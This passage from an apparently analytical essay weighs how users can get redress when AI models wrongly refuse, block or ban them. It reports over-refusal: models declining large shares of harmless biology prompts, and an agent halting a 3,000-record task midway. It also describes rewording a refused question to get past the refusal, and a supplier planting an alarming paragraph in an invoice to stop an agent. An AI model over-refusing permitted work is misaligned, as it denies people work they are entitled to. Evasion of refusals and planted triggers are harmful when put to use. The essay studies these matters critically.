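For the most dangerous subjects, this rules out platform practices that favour the user when there is doubt, such as YouTube's 30-day rule for copyright claims, but it still leaves room for some kinds of appeal. A reviewer could conclude that the researcher did nothing wrong, clear the block from the account's record, refund the charge and suggest applying for verified access, all without releasing the answer. This would matter to someone who fears losing the account. The developer can also keep counting the harmless questions it blocks, which it needs to do to decide whether the safety margin justifies blocking them.

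None of this applies to a satirical limerick. If a reviewer wrongly allows one, the world has an extra bad limerick.

### Rephrasing, and the agent that stops halfway

The owner of a removed video usually has to wait for a reviewer, but a user can reword a question that an AI assistant refuses and ask again at once, which often works. One person in El Touny's small survey asked ChatGPT about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. ChatGPT refused on safety grounds, then answered a rephrased version of the question.

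Jordan's results suggest that rewording can work very well if the user is willing to ask for something else. The study took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and reworded each as a request to explain the same topic. Models answered 263 of the new versions on every try. But a programmer who needed the code would get only an explanation.

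After a refusal, asking for less in the same conversation can help or hurt, depending on the model. Jordan had models refuse an extreme request for a negative judgement about real institutions, then asked for a milder one. Opus 5 gave the milder judgement 66 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent when nothing came before the request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 25 percent to 2 percent. Few users could guess whether to keep asking a particular model or start a new conversation.

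Some wrongful refusals don't need a formal remedy because the user can quickly retry. For a person typing short questions, retrying is often better than any appeal.

A wrongful refusal is harder to work around when nobody is there to retry. Suppose a hospital pharmacist leaves an AI agent, an assistant that carries out long tasks by itself, to update 3,000 medicine records overnight. At record 1,400, a sentence in an attached report about a poisoning triggers a safety classifier. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a weaker model would normally take over in its agent products, Claude Code and Cowork. But the work pauses if the pharmacist has turned off this switching, and it may end if the hospital built its own agent without a fallback.

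Suppose an agent converting 3,000 records overnight refuses to continue after the first 1,400. In the morning, 1,400 records are in the new format and 1,600 are in the old one, which may be worse than if the agent had never started. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about automated biology research, where a refusal at any step stops the whole chain of work.

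The usual appeal fits this case badly. The pharmacist didn't write the sentence, so can't explain the intention behind it, and may never have read the report. Winning the appeal wouldn't recover the time lost that night. A supplier who didn't want an agent to examine its invoices could also hide an alarming paragraph in one of them, a kind of abuse with no close parallel in appeals about one's own posts.

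Notice, however, becomes more important. When the agent stops, the pharmacist needs a message naming the file that caused it to stop. Better still, the agent could set that file aside, finish the other records and list what it skipped. That would work whenever the rest of the task doesn't depend on the blocked file, and it wouldn't need a reviewer.

### Whether competition is enough

If users can go elsewhere in seconds, perhaps developers don't need to offer any redress. This argument is serious, and it is stronger for assistants than it ever was for platforms. Someone can paste a question that Claude refused into Gemini and lose only the time it takes, but a user whose post Facebook removed can't take their Facebook friends to another site.

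The alternatives really do differ. When Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the Gaza war, El Touny got summaries from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Weidener and colleagues found a much wider spread in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein research, which differed only in whether the protein came from ordinary human biology, a serious pathogen, or a toxin or tightly regulated organism. On the harmless human versions, the refusal rates of 19 models were:

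| Model | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 32–33% |
| The other 13 models | 0–6% |

A biologist refused by the first three could go to Grok 4.20, which refused 3 percent of these prompts. It still refused every request in a separate set that any careful model should refuse. Developers know customers notice the difference, and Weidener and colleagues say developers now compete openly on who refuses least. Competition needs no forms or reviewers, and it exposes no private conversations to the company's staff. It also works before the charity's deadline. A developer that blocks too much will lose customers until it stops, while one with good reasons for a wide safety margin can keep it and accept losing some customers.

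But users have to know that something went wrong before they can leave, and Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI research gave them no sign. Some might have switched because the answers were poor, but the company wouldn't have learned which decisions were mistakes.

Users who switch products may also end up with the same model. Suzor points out that governments and companies increasingly build applications on the same few models. A nurse could try the hospital's drug tool and then a medical publisher's chatbot without knowing that both send the question to Claude. Researchers call this reliance on shared models algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with a way to measure how often systems with shared components exclude the same people.

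Separate models can fail in similar ways too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, though it wasn't about refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI both run extra checks on biology and cybersecurity. If the three strictest models in the table refused harmless prompts independently, all three would still refuse about 41 percent of them. Shared ideas about what sounds dangerous would raise that figure.

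How much this matters is open to dispute. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that relying on a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere. The protein results partly support this doubt, since 13 of the 19 models would have answered nearly all the harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1 refused very few prompts, and they tended to be different from the ones Anthropic's models refused. In May 2026, someone with a harmless biology question who was willing to try several companies' models would almost certainly have found an answer.

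The same results show a worse problem with relying on competition. Of the 13 models that rarely refused harmless prompts, only Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also refused at least 95 percent of the plainly harmful set. Three of the others refused 1 of 75 attempts. A biologist who switches can't easily tell whether the new model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or answers almost everything, and has no particular reason to care. Competition therefore makes companies lose users over rightful blocks as well as wrongful ones, while a reviewer or an audit can separate the two.

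Competition also does not reliably make the original developer improve. Opus 4.5 refused 33 percent of the harmless prompts and Opus 4.7 refused 77 percent, while both refused every prompt in the riskiest group. Anthropic has since replaced these models, and it loosened Fable 5's biology block in August, possibly with customers in mind, but competition did not prevent the earlier increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

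Many people can't switch freely. El Touny asks what happens to someone whose country or employer offers only Copilot. Leaving can also mean giving up something useful. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) complained that Claude kept suspecting harmless requests of being "nefarious", and thought Gemini was better value. But Grush had hesitated to leave because Claude was so good at following long conversations.

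Competition works well as a remedy when users can see the refusal and a rival would handle the request better. But it is a poor reason to withhold notice of refusals or error figures, because users need both to choose well.

### Account bans

Most of these difficulties disappear when a developer bans someone's account:

| | Removed post | Refused answer | Banned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can restore | The post | Nothing; it has to produce a new answer | The account and, if the company kept them, its conversations and settings |
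| Use of a late reversal | Often some | Usually little | Usually a lot |
| Decision to review | One recorded decision | A classifier block, or one of several replies the model might have given | One recorded decision |
| What the user can do meanwhile | Post elsewhere, without the same followers | Rephrase or ask a rival | Start again with a rival |
| If the reversal was a mistake | Remove the post again | The answer is out | Ban the account again |
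| What a reviewer has to read | Usually something the user had shared | A private conversation | Perhaps many private conversations |

An appeal against a ban is worth winning even if it is slow. It also raises no difficult question about whose speech is at stake, because the user is asking for access to a service rather than a particular answer.

Mistakenly reversing an account ban is also less dangerous than mistakenly reversing a refusal. Safety classifiers still check every request from a restored account, so restoring it doesn't in itself release instructions for growing a pathogen. An attacker who gets an account back could do harm before the next ban, and the developer may want to monitor the account for a while, but the risk is much closer to the one Facebook takes when it restores an account.

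Privacy is the main exception, because a company that banned someone over a pattern of prompts may need to read weeks of conversations to check its decision. But the user has asked for the review, and the company has presumably already read some of those conversations to justify the ban.

OpenAI's temporary account-wide checks fall between a refusal and a ban. Further risky-looking activity can extend them, and pressing thumbs-down on a blocked answer doesn't immediately lift them. They could continue indefinitely for a security engineer whose work looks suspicious every week. An appeal would suit this case because a reviewer could end the account-wide checks while the ordinary safeguards continued to screen each request.
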